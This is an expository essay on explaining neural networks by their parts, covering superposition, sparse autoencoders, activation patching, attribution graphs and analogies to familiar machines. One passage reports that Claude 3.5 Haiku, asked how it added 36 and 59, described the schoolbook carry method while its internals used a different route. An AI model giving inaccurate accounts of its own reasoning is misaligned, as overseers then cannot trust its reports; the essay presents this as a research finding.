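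Carl Craver, in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007), proposed a test for whether something inside a system belongs to the mechanism for a given behaviour. Changing the component has to change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour has to change what the component does. Three things attached to a steam engine show why the test runs in both directions:

| | Does changing it change how well the engine holds its speed? | Does it act differently when the engine's speed has to be corrected? |
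|---|---|---|
| Governor valve | yes | yes |
| Bolts that hold the governor to the engine | yes, if they come loose | no |
| Dial that shows the speed | no | yes |

Only the valve passes the test. The bolts are a background condition, and the dial only registers what happens. In the exclusive-or network, h₂ also passes. Deleting it when both inputs are on changes the output from 0 to 2, and turning both inputs on switches h₂ on.

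Deleting h₂ when only one input is on changes nothing, so an experimenter who tested only that case would wrongly conclude that h₂ has no role. A part with a backup can also fail the test, because the backup takes over when the part is removed. It is hard, too, to change a whole system's behaviour without acting directly on some of its parts. Increasing an engine's load, for example, slows the flywheel, which then moves the valve. In practice, the second half of the test mostly consists of putting the system to work and checking which parts respond.

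Even with a test for parts, people have to decide how finely to divide a machine. Machamer and colleagues observe that researchers in each field stop at parts they consider unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and leave out the quantum physics of chemical bonds. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply the same point to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They reject the assumption that a network has a single correct decomposition, and recommend judging each decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene. A coarse division and a fine one may both be useful, but not all divisions are equally good, because a proposed part can still fail Craver's test.

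### Why a law or a correlation is not enough

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers thought that to explain an event was to show that it followed from a law. Bechtel and Abrahamsen object that in biology a law often just describes what needs explaining. Their example is ATP, the molecule in which cells store energy from food. In the last phase of storing this energy, a cell makes at most three molecules of ATP for each oxygen atom it uses up. Someone can use this rule to predict a cell's maximum output without knowing why the limit is three. The explanation is that the ATP-making step occurs three times in the chain of reactions that turns the oxygen into water.

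The difference matters when a machine breaks. Suppose an engine with a Watt governor begins to race whenever its load drops. Rust may have seized the pivots of the arms, a pin in the linkage may have broken, or the valve may be so worn that steam leaks past it. A mechanic who knows only a law relating load to speed in working engines can tell that something is wrong, but not what. Records of earlier breakdowns might show that pivots fail most often, which is a good reason to check them first, but not which part has failed this time.

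Only a mechanic who knows what each part should be doing when the engine races can find the fault by watching the parts. If the arms hang down, the pivots have seized. If the arms swing out and the valve doesn't move, the linkage has broken. If the valve closes and the engine still races, the valve is leaking.

An explanation by parts can be clear and still be false, as Machamer and colleagues emphasize. In 1954 James Watson adapted a proposal by the physicist George Gamow to explain how cells put amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. He suggested that the molecule RNA has holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid drops into the hole it fits. Neighbouring amino acids then bond to form the protein. This explanation was false, even though the parts he named could have put the amino acids in order and the idea agreed with what biologists knew at the time.

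The theory that amino acids line up by fitting into holes in RNA failed because the holes would have varied too little to produce such varied proteins. Most of a cell's RNA is in ribosomes, and researchers found that this RNA was very similar across species whose DNA was very different. Biologists kept the idea that RNA was involved, but replaced the fitting of shapes with weak chemical bonds and discovered two more types of RNA that do most of the ordering. The advantage of explaining by parts here was that evidence could contradict one step of the explanation without contradicting the rest. Researchers who had only a rule connecting DNA to finished proteins would have had no intermediate step to replace.

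### Would training produce parts?

The watchmaker argument applies to things that evolve or that people assemble. Nobody assembles the finished workings of a neural network, so mechanists need another reason to expect it to have parts. Rabiza says that specialized components emerge during training, often without the designers anticipating them. But Simon himself observed that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems. Unless training favours such systems, there is no reason to assume that a trained network is one.

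The watchmaker argument applies to neural networks only if something in training destroys partial progress that cannot hold together by itself, as phone calls destroyed Tempus's unfinished watches. Interrupting training doesn't do this, because engineers can save a half-trained network's weights, switch off the computer and carry on a week later.

The corrections made during training are a better candidate. A correction for one example changes weights that the network also uses for others. Suppose a language model has half learned to handle dates, using thousands of weights that also serve other purposes. Corrections for recipes and football reports will keep disturbing those weights. An ability that depended on a few weights with no other use would be safer, like one of Hora's groups. A network that learns one task and then another can lose the first, a problem known as catastrophic interference.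 Bechtel reports that a modular design avoids it.

But corrections, unlike telephone calls, are not random. If training on recipes makes the network worse at handling dates, the next text containing a date produces a larger error, and the resulting correction repairs some of the damage. The repair comes soon when the examples are in mixed order. An ability spread across the whole network can therefore survive as long as all the weights keep adjusting to each other.

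Each dial on Simon's safe clicks at the same number whatever the other dials show, because the lock consists of ten independent parts. Training also gives feedback on every weight, but the best change to one weight depends on the current values of the others, as if turning one dial moved the click on all the rest. In the exclusive-or network, when both inputs are on, the correction to the weight from h₁ depends on how much h₂ subtracts. Training can still make progress because it changes every weight a little at each step. A network can therefore learn in a reasonable time without the stable sub-assemblies that Tempus needed.

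Engineers sometimes add random interruptions on purpose. One technique, dropout, switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network learns to work when some are missing. Dropout looks more like the telephone, but it needn't produce separate parts, because a network can also cope with missing units by spreading each ability over more units than it needs.

There is better evidence that training can divide tasks among parts that already exist. Bechtel describes an experiment by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, who trained three separate networks and a fourth that selected which of them would respond. The system had to identify either a letter or its location. A network without hidden units learned to identify location, and one with hidden units learned to identify the letter, although nobody had assigned them these tasks. But the researchers had separated the networks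 before training, which only determined what each network did.

A transformer has ready-made divisions too, such as its layers and attention heads, but they all add their results to the same running vector. Simon met a similar difficulty with the economy, where most industries interact strongly with only a few others, but nearly all are strongly linked to consumption. He had to handle consumption as a special case before he could treat the rest of the economy as nearly decomposable.

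## How a neural network is explained by its parts

A transformer's layers and attention heads are too large to serve as parts in an explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have found interesting roles for them in particular behaviours, but that they also play many unrelated roles elsewhere. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains trained networks by their parts, has therefore looked for smaller ones. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the field's task as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, much as one might reverse-engineer compiled software. It calls the basic parts features. A circuit is a set of features, linked by weights, that carries out one task.

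Williams and colleagues warn that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the property of the input that the pattern represents, such as a curve in a picture. Explanation by parts concerns the pattern, because only something inside the network can affect its output.

### Why single neurons failed

The obvious small part to use in explaining a network is the neuron, the usual name for one unit of a layer. Neurons worked well for explaining parts of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Rabiza describes a 2021 explanation by OpenAI researchers of how this network detects curves. They sorted the neurons in its early layers into families and traced the weights between them. Neurons that respond to simple stripes and edges feed neurons that respond to fragments of lines, which feed neurons for lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors. The researchers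 then set the weights of a blank network by hand to copy this arrangement, and its curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. Few explanations of a network have passed such a strict test, which requires building the proposed mechanism and running it.

Neurons in language models mostly make poor parts for an explanation, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a neuron could pass Craver's test for four different tasks without anyone being able to say what its function is.

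### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network has to record whether a text contains Hebrew, a DNA sequence or a recipe, using a vector with only two entries. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

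- Hebrew: (1, 0)
- DNA: (−0.5, 0.87)
- recipe: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a text by adding up the directions of the features present in it. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. A text with only the Hebrew feature gives the vector (1, 0). The reading for Hebrew is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for DNA is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0. The recipe reading also becomes 0.

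| Present in the text | Stored vector | Hebrew reading | DNA reading | Recipe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DNA | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| recipe | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hebrew and DNA | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present. Two features interfere with each other, so each appears at half strength, and a text with all three gives the same readings as a text with none.

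The three directions are more accurate than giving Hebrew and DNA an entry each and never recording recipes when the features rarely coincide. If each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, leaving out recipes gives an average squared error of 0.01 per text, while the three directions give about 0.00015, more than 60 times less. But if each feature is present in half of all texts, two or more coincide half the time, and the three directions do slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5.

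Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found a similar switch in small networks they trained. One network had to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were rare, networks stored extra ones in superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions.

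In the example with three features, studying the vector one entry at a time would be misleading. The first entry changes whenever any of the features is present, and the second rises for DNA and falls for recipes. Both entries are polysemantic, although each feature has a definite direction.

### Finding the directions

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find candidates. It takes a vector of activations, x, from the network they are studying, rewrites it as a longer list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

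- f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)
- x̂ = W₂f + b₂
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

In the first line, each row of the weights W₁ responds to one candidate feature, and the constants b₁ set how strong a response must be to count. In the second line, each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant vector b₂.

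Training makes the loss as small as possible. The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, so it is larger when the list of features leaves out information. The second term is λ times the total feature strength, and minimizing it pushes most features to zero.

The three directions above show why the penalty on strengths is necessary. They add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged. Hebrew at strength 1 rebuilds the vector (1, 0) perfectly, but so does Hebrew at 1.5 with DNA and recipe at 0.5 each. The penalty is λ for the first list of strengths and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the list with a single feature, which is also the one a person can read.

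The penalty also distorts the result a little. With λ at 0.1, the best strength for Hebrew is 0.95, because lowering it from 1 reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. A larger λ gives shorter lists and a less accurate copy of the activations. Researchers also have to fix the length of the directions in W₂, or training could remove most of the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction.

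Rabiza reports an early success from 2023, when researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a small transformer. Their autoencoders used 8 billion data points to rewrite the activations of a 512-neuron layer as more than 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text, DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements. A human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which. In another test, a language model wrote a short description of each feature or neuron, and a second model used the description to predict when that feature or neuron would be active. These predictions were also more accurate for features.

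The researchers could choose how many features to look for, and a larger number gave finer ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already chosen to assume that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. The ratings show that people can describe when a feature is active, but they can't confirm that assumption or establish what the feature does to the network's output.

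### Copying one activation into another run

To find out what a part does, researchers intervene on it. Deleting it is the simplest way, but this can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Activation patching avoids part of that problem by replacing an activation with one that the same network produced for a different input:

1. Run the network on one input and record the output.
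2. Run it on a contrasting input and save the activations.
3. Run the original input again, but put one saved activation in place of the network's own.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the output for the contrasting input.

The usual measure of a patch's effect is the change it causes in the output, divided by the difference between the two unpatched outputs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it changed the output by that full difference.

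The exclusive-or network is a good test case because we already understand how it works. For the original input (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0. For the contrasting input (0, 1), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1.

| Activation copied across | Calculation | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 − 2 × 1 | −1 | −1 |
| h₂ | 2 − 2 × 0 | 2 | 2 |
| both | 1 − 2 × 0 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off an input lowers the count and also stops the subtraction, so the output is right only when both units change. Copying only one unit's activation produces −1 or 2, which the network never outputs by itself, because the two activations are normal individually but not in combination. The scores still show that the two units push the output in opposite directions, which can't be learned from the inputs and outputs alone.

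Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

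A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model uses an intermediate step. The researchers also found direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so the model uses a shortcut as well.

The swap also helps to justify calling these features "Texas" and "California". Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Harding for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activation misrepresent. This last condition means that if researchers copy the activation into an input that lacks the property, the network should treat that input as if it had it. With the California features active, the network treated a sentence about Dallas as if it were about a city in California.

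### A more readable stand-in

The swap tested one step that the researchers already suspected. To discover a whole chain of steps, researchers need to know how features affect each other, and sparse autoencoders make this difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in 2024 that a feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own threshold, so tracing a feature through a layer produces a circuit too large to handle. They used transcoders instead. A transcoder takes the same input as a layer and predicts the layer's output using many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

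Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of the wide layer there and of every later one. With l standing for the layer, the equations are:

- a(l) = J(V(l) x(l))
- ŷ(l) = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + … + W(l→l) a(l)
- loss = Σ ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here x(l) is the running vector, a(l) the list of feature strengths, y(l) the actual output of the wide layer, and ŷ(l) the prediction of that output. V(l) and W hold the transcoder's weights, and J sets every strength below a threshold to zero.

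As before, the loss penalizes both inaccurate predictions and the use of many features at once. The first term is summed over the layers and the second over all features. The second term multiplies each feature's strength aᵢ by the length of its output weights, ‖wᵢ‖, so shrinking one and enlarging the other to compensate does not lower the penalty. The function tanh levels off at 1, and the constant c sets how soon. Once a feature is clearly active, extra strength adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

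The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token. Its predictions of the wide layers' outputs had a normalised error of 21.7%. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the researchers replaced the wide layers with a transcoder. The modified model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which included only prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence.

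A stand-in that agrees with the network half the time is not accurate enough, so the researchers repair it separately for each prompt. They copy the real network's attention patterns, which determine the tokens each head draws on, and hold them fixed. They also add error terms equal to the difference between the predicted outputs and the real ones. These terms guarantee that the repaired stand-in gives exactly the same output as the network, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

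The researchers use the repaired stand-in to compute an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features, the input tokens and the error terms lead to the output. A connection's strength is the strength of its source feature times the weight between the two features. If a feature has strength 3 and its weight to another is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the other's input. Because the attention patterns are fixed, each feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections.

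Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes the features with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The researchers then manually group features that seem to play the same role in the prompt.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good subject for this method because researchers can check exactly what each feature responds to. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted, for each feature, the pairs that activated it. A feature that responds to the size of the total appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits as a regular grid. The researchers used the plots to correct some of their labels. Based on examples of ordinary text, they had labeled one feature as responding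 to any sum ending in 5, but its plot showed that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main kinds of path that run in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to one number | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Responds to the pair | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
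| Responds to the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The rough path supports 92 and its neighbours, and the last-digit path supports 5, 15, 25 and so on. Both support 95. The estimate can be imprecise, since any value between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5. No step has to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, because the rough estimate already covers both numbers in full.

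The features in the middle row, which the researchers call lookup-table features, provide a necessary intermediate step because a single feature cannot detect sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither makes 5, because the two pairs of sums have the same combined inputs. Exclusive-or needs a hidden layer for the same reason.

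The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the real network. They set a group of features to the negative of its normal strength and measured how the other groups and the answer changed. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened and the rough path stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed the features for the rough size of either number, the rough path weakened and the last-digit path did not.

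This selective damage is good evidence for two separate paths, but the wrong answers are harder to interpret. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should produce 92, but the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such numbers. They also generally intervened at whichever layers gave the largest effect, so the sizes of the effects are weaker evidence than their pattern.

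A better test comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup-table feature active in a list of references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again adds numbers ending in 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the explanation implies, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

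They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone, and the school method doesn't use estimates such as "near 92". The interventions are also evidence against the model's account. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, so disturbing the last-digit path should also have disrupted the size of the answer, and it mostly didn't.

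Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add as training corrected its weights, so its description need not match its calculation.

### How often the method succeeds

Addition is one of the method's best cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is based on their judgement of their own explanations, and they call it hard to quantify. They also acknowledge that the cases they published were the successes.

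Many of the failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended, the model correctly answers "B", which stands for 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, which is what a person would want to know, because that step depends on the attention patterns. The researchers had to look outside the graph to find features that seem to mark the correct option.

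Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs in a joint report hosted on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. The public software package *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, computes the graphs for any model that already has trained transcoders. It also lets users set features to chosen values, so outsiders can test an explanation themselves.

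The method also works on models that don't handle human language. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) applies it to ESM2, a 2022 model trained on protein sequences. The stand-in recovered 82–89% of the original model's performance. This measures how well the stand-in replaces the model, so it can't be compared directly with the quarter of prompts for which a person found the explanation satisfying.

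### Can a network be a mechanism at all?

Some philosophers would object that none of this is mechanistic explanation, because a neural network has no parts in the ordinary sense. A feature is a direction in a space of numbers, not a piece of metal like a governor's arm. Rabiza traces the objection to a strict standard, associated with Craver, that requires a mechanistic explanation to describe every relevant part and operation. A network's specification leaves out the hardware. Its neurons aren't separate objects in the computer, which usually simulates them by multiplying large tables of numbers.

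Rabiza replies first that the specification still restricts the hardware, since any machine that runs the network must have enough distinct states and change between them in the right way. An explanation in terms of features is therefore a mechanism sketch that deliberately omits the physical details. The second reply is that this omission does little harm, because people who want to understand or improve a network rarely need to know about its chips, though there are exceptions, such as when a large model runs on a phone.

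His other reply is that computing systems are functional mechanisms, which are defined by their purposes. He cites the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's example of the Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a paper tape and a device that reads and writes on it. We can explain its results by what the tape and the device do, without building one.

The reply about hardware is the more convincing of the two. When researchers swap Texas for California, they change numbers in a real computer's memory, and a different word appears on the screen. This is ordinary cause and effect, even if the feature occupies no single place on a chip. The Turing machine is less like a trained network, because its inventor specified what the tape and the device were for, while nobody specified a feature for adding 6 and 9. Cummins's idea of function fits the network better, because it defines a part's function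 as just what the part contributes to an ability of the whole.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave hardware out of their definition of a mechanistic explanation of a network. They require four things of it:

- It is model-level, which means that it explains the network itself and not the product around it, which may include a search tool or several models working together.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to ideas that help people predict it.
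- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it follows the process from input to output step by step, without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, which means that a test could show it to be wrong.

The explanation of 36 + 59 meets the first requirement, and the interventions allow it to meet the last. It meets the others only partly, because the researchers grouped its features by hand and because the error terms and fixed attention patterns leave parts of the process unexplained.

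Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results closely match the network's activations at each layer. The model's account of carrying the 1 is behaviourally faithful for the sums the model gets right, because it gives the same answers, but its intermediate steps are wrong. Each of the two exclusive-or networks is a behaviourally faithful account of the other but a false account of its internal workings.

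Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder could reproduce a network's activations perfectly on its training text and yet compute them differently. When they made the same change in the stand-in and in the real network, the effects were similar one layer later and then increasingly diverged. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates one way this can happen, using a small logical network whose workings were already known. The transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour. The penalty on active features, which makes the graphs readable, can favour this replacement.

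## The case for explaining a machine by a familiar one

A transcoder is a readable machine that researchers build to behave like a network they can't read. Comparing the network to a machine that people already understand takes much less work. The philosopher Mary Hesse and the psychologist Dedre Gentner give the best reasons for thinking that such a comparison can explain a machine. Many would accept the comparison only as a teaching aid, because saying that a cistern is like a thermostat doesn't describe anything inside the cistern.

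### Bees and billiard balls

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell once compared the molecules of a gas to a swarm of bees. This helps readers picture fast, disorderly motion, but nobody would study bees to learn about gases. Physicists did use what they knew about colliding balls for that purpose. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Hesse takes billiard balls as her example and divides an analogy into three parts:

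- The positive analogy is what the two things share. Molecules and billiard balls both move and collide.
- The negative analogy is where they differ. Billiard balls have colours and molecules don't.
- The neutral analogy is everything about the familiar thing that may or may not be true of the unfamiliar one.

Hesse thought that the neutral analogy makes a comparison productive. The physicist Pierre Duhem had argued that a model only helps people think of a theory, and that they can discard the model once they have the equations. Hesse replied that the equations alone don't suggest how to extend the theory to new cases. Her reason, according to a passage reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, was that people can extend a theory by extending its analogy, because they know more about the analogy than about the theory's own subject.

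For example, Maxwell studied the viscosity of gases, which is the drag between layers of gas that move at different speeds. If molecules behave like small balls, the drag comes from balls that cross into another layer and bring their old speed with them. Doubling the density doubles the number of balls that cross. But each ball then travels half as far between collisions, so it comes from a layer whose speed is half as different. The two effects cancel, so the viscosity of a gas should not depend on its density. Maxwell found this surprising, and his experiments later confirmed it.

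An analogy can also show that an idea is worth pursuing before anyone can test it. Gentner and Markman (1997) describe how Johannes Kepler came to think that a power from the sun moves the planets. This seemed to require action at a distance, which physicists of the time thought absurd. Kepler answered by comparing the power to light, which also leaves the sun and affects distant planets.

Hesse set conditions for trusting an inference about the neutral part. In the familiar thing, the property in question must be causally connected to properties that both things share, and there must be no known difference that breaks the connection. A thermostat turns the heating on when an open window lets heat out, because it responds to any fall in temperature. A cistern responds to any fall in its water level, so we can reasonably infer that it will respond to a leak. We can't infer that it will stop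 working in a power cut, as a thermostat may, because the thermostat runs on electricity and we know that the cistern doesn't.

Learners often miss the differences between the two things being compared. Science-Education-Research, a website about science teaching, mentions a study of students who had met the comparison between an atom and the solar system. More of them thought that gravity holds the electrons in place than thought that electricity does.

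### Mapping a thermostat onto a cistern

Hesse's division doesn't explain how people decide which properties to carry over. Gentner (1983) begins *Structure-Mapping* with the comparison "An electric battery is like a reservoir", meaning that both store energy and release it to power other things. Adding that both tend to be cylindrical doesn't improve the analogy, so its strength can't depend on how many properties they share.

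Gentner distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. In her theory, people interpreting an analogy discard attributes, try to keep relations, and prefer relations that belong to a connected system. She calls this preference the systematicity principle.

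The principle explains why people who compare the atom to the solar system carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than a planet, but not the fact that it is hotter. Mass belongs to a system that also includes attraction, distance and motion, so a change in one of them affects the others, while heat is not part of that system.

The same rules produce this mapping from a thermostat to a cistern:

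| Room with a thermostat | Cistern | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|
| The thermostat is white | – | No, this is an attribute |
| The thermostat is smaller than the radiator | – | No, this relation is isolated |
| The thermostat responds to the temperature | The float responds to the water level | Yes |
| The thermostat controls the heating | The float controls the valve | Yes |
| The heating raises the temperature | The open valve raises the water level | Yes |
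| A low temperature causes the heating to come on, which ends the low temperature | A low water level causes the valve to open, which ends the low water level | Yes, this connects the three relations above |

The rules would also carry over the thermostat's on-off switching, because it belongs to the connected system, even though the float doesn't switch on and off. Gentner accepts such results because her rules select candidates only by their structure, and whether a candidate is true is a separate question.

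The last row of the table is the best argument that an analogy can explain something. It amounts to a functional analysis, in Cummins's sense, of the cistern's ability to stay full. The analogy provides this analysis because somebody has already worked it out for the thermostat.

Gentner also explains why very close comparisons are less useful. She and a colleague watched someone trying to understand water in a narrowing pipe. He first thought of water in a narrowed hose, then of trains that speed up or slow down and balls that hit walls, and finally stated the general law that links speed and pressure. A hose is easy to think of, but it has so much in common with a pipe that the comparison doesn't show which features matter. For the same reason, someone who doesn't know how one chatbot works will learn little from hearing that it is like another.

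In Gentner's experiments, people wrote down what comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant. Their interpretations contained more relations than attributes, though their descriptions of single objects did not. They gave the highest ratings to the analogies that had prompted the most relations. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) reports general agreement that people interpret analogies by structure mapping. She is not an impartial judge of her own theory, but Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) name many other researchers, including Hesse, whose accounts use similar principles.

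Hesse allows two properties to match if they are similar, but Gentner requires the same relation to hold in both things. She objects that we would otherwise have to explain the similarity of the properties by the similarity of their components, and so on without end. Her standard is useful for neural networks because people often apply one word, such as "memory" or "learning", to two different relations.

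### Five machines that resemble a network

Many people compare AI to a search engine or a calculator. Researchers and writers have proposed more detailed comparisons, and Hesse's three parts help to compare them:

| Familiar machine | What carries over | What does not | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled software | A long list of numbers determines what the machine does with any input | A person wrote the program and named its variables | Whether a network's activations divide into anything like variables |
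| Autocomplete | The machine ranks possible next words, and the text grows one word at a time | A phone keyboard has no tools to operate and no training in following instructions | Whether the model plans beyond the next word |
| Lossy compression | The file is smaller than the original, and plausible guesses replace lost detail | Nobody can decompress the weights to recover a list of documents | How much a network stores as text and how much as general methods |
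| Database or key-value store | The input determines which stored content affects the output | A network has no separate records | Whether one fact has one location |
| Button-pushing explorer | An AI agent acts, observes the result and acts again | The explorer's weights change as it plays, and a deployed model's don't | Whether the agent can work out the rules of a new situation without much trial and error |

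Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, develops the software comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). He compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, and its activations to the computer's memory. A program has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by listing its outputs. Reverse engineers read the code instead, but first they have to work out what each memory location represents. Olah concludes that researchers also need to find a network's variables.

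This comparison has been productive in Hesse's sense, because it led researchers to look for features in a network as they would look for variables in a program. It also has an important negative part, where the two machines differ. Someone who reverse-engineers a program can usually examine one memory location without reading the others, whereas features in superposition share neurons.

The comparison with autocomplete accurately describes how a language model produces text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to treat the training task as a description of the whole system. A company trains the model further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences, and often connects it to search or other tools. The model can use the tools' results in its next prediction, so a system that only predicts tokens can still carry out a long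 task.

Researchers can test whether a model plans ahead by examining its internals. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the first line of a couplet, "The soldier marched into the night". Before the model began the second line, they found a representation of "fight" in its activations, and the line did end with "the coming fight". When they replaced this representation with one of "light", the line ended with "morning light". The word before the rhyme had changed too, from "coming" to "morning", so the model had chosen it to suit a rhyme it had not yet written. The model was still predicting one token at a time, so "autocomplete" correctly described its output but suggested the wrong account of how it chose the words.

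The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang proposed the comparison with lossy compression in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He begins with a photocopier that, when copying a floor plan, printed the same area in three rooms of different sizes. The three labels looked similar, so the copier stored only one of them to save memory. The copy looked sharp, which made the error hard to spot without the original. Chiang suggests that a chatbot's false statements arise in a similar way, when the model fills gaps in what it has stored.

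Part of this comparison is exact. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, a compression program can use the model to store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten. Training a language model minimizes the average number of bits per token, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. But this kind of compression is lossless because the stored bits correct every wrong guess, whereas Chiang's comparison is about the weights alone, without those corrections.

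Chiang also tested the comparison with arithmetic. GPT-3 added small numbers correctly but often failed with large ones, apparently because it didn't carry the 1, and he concluded that it had not derived the principles of arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't carry the 1 either, but it adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a last digit, and "a blurry copy of sums on the web" is a poor description of that method.

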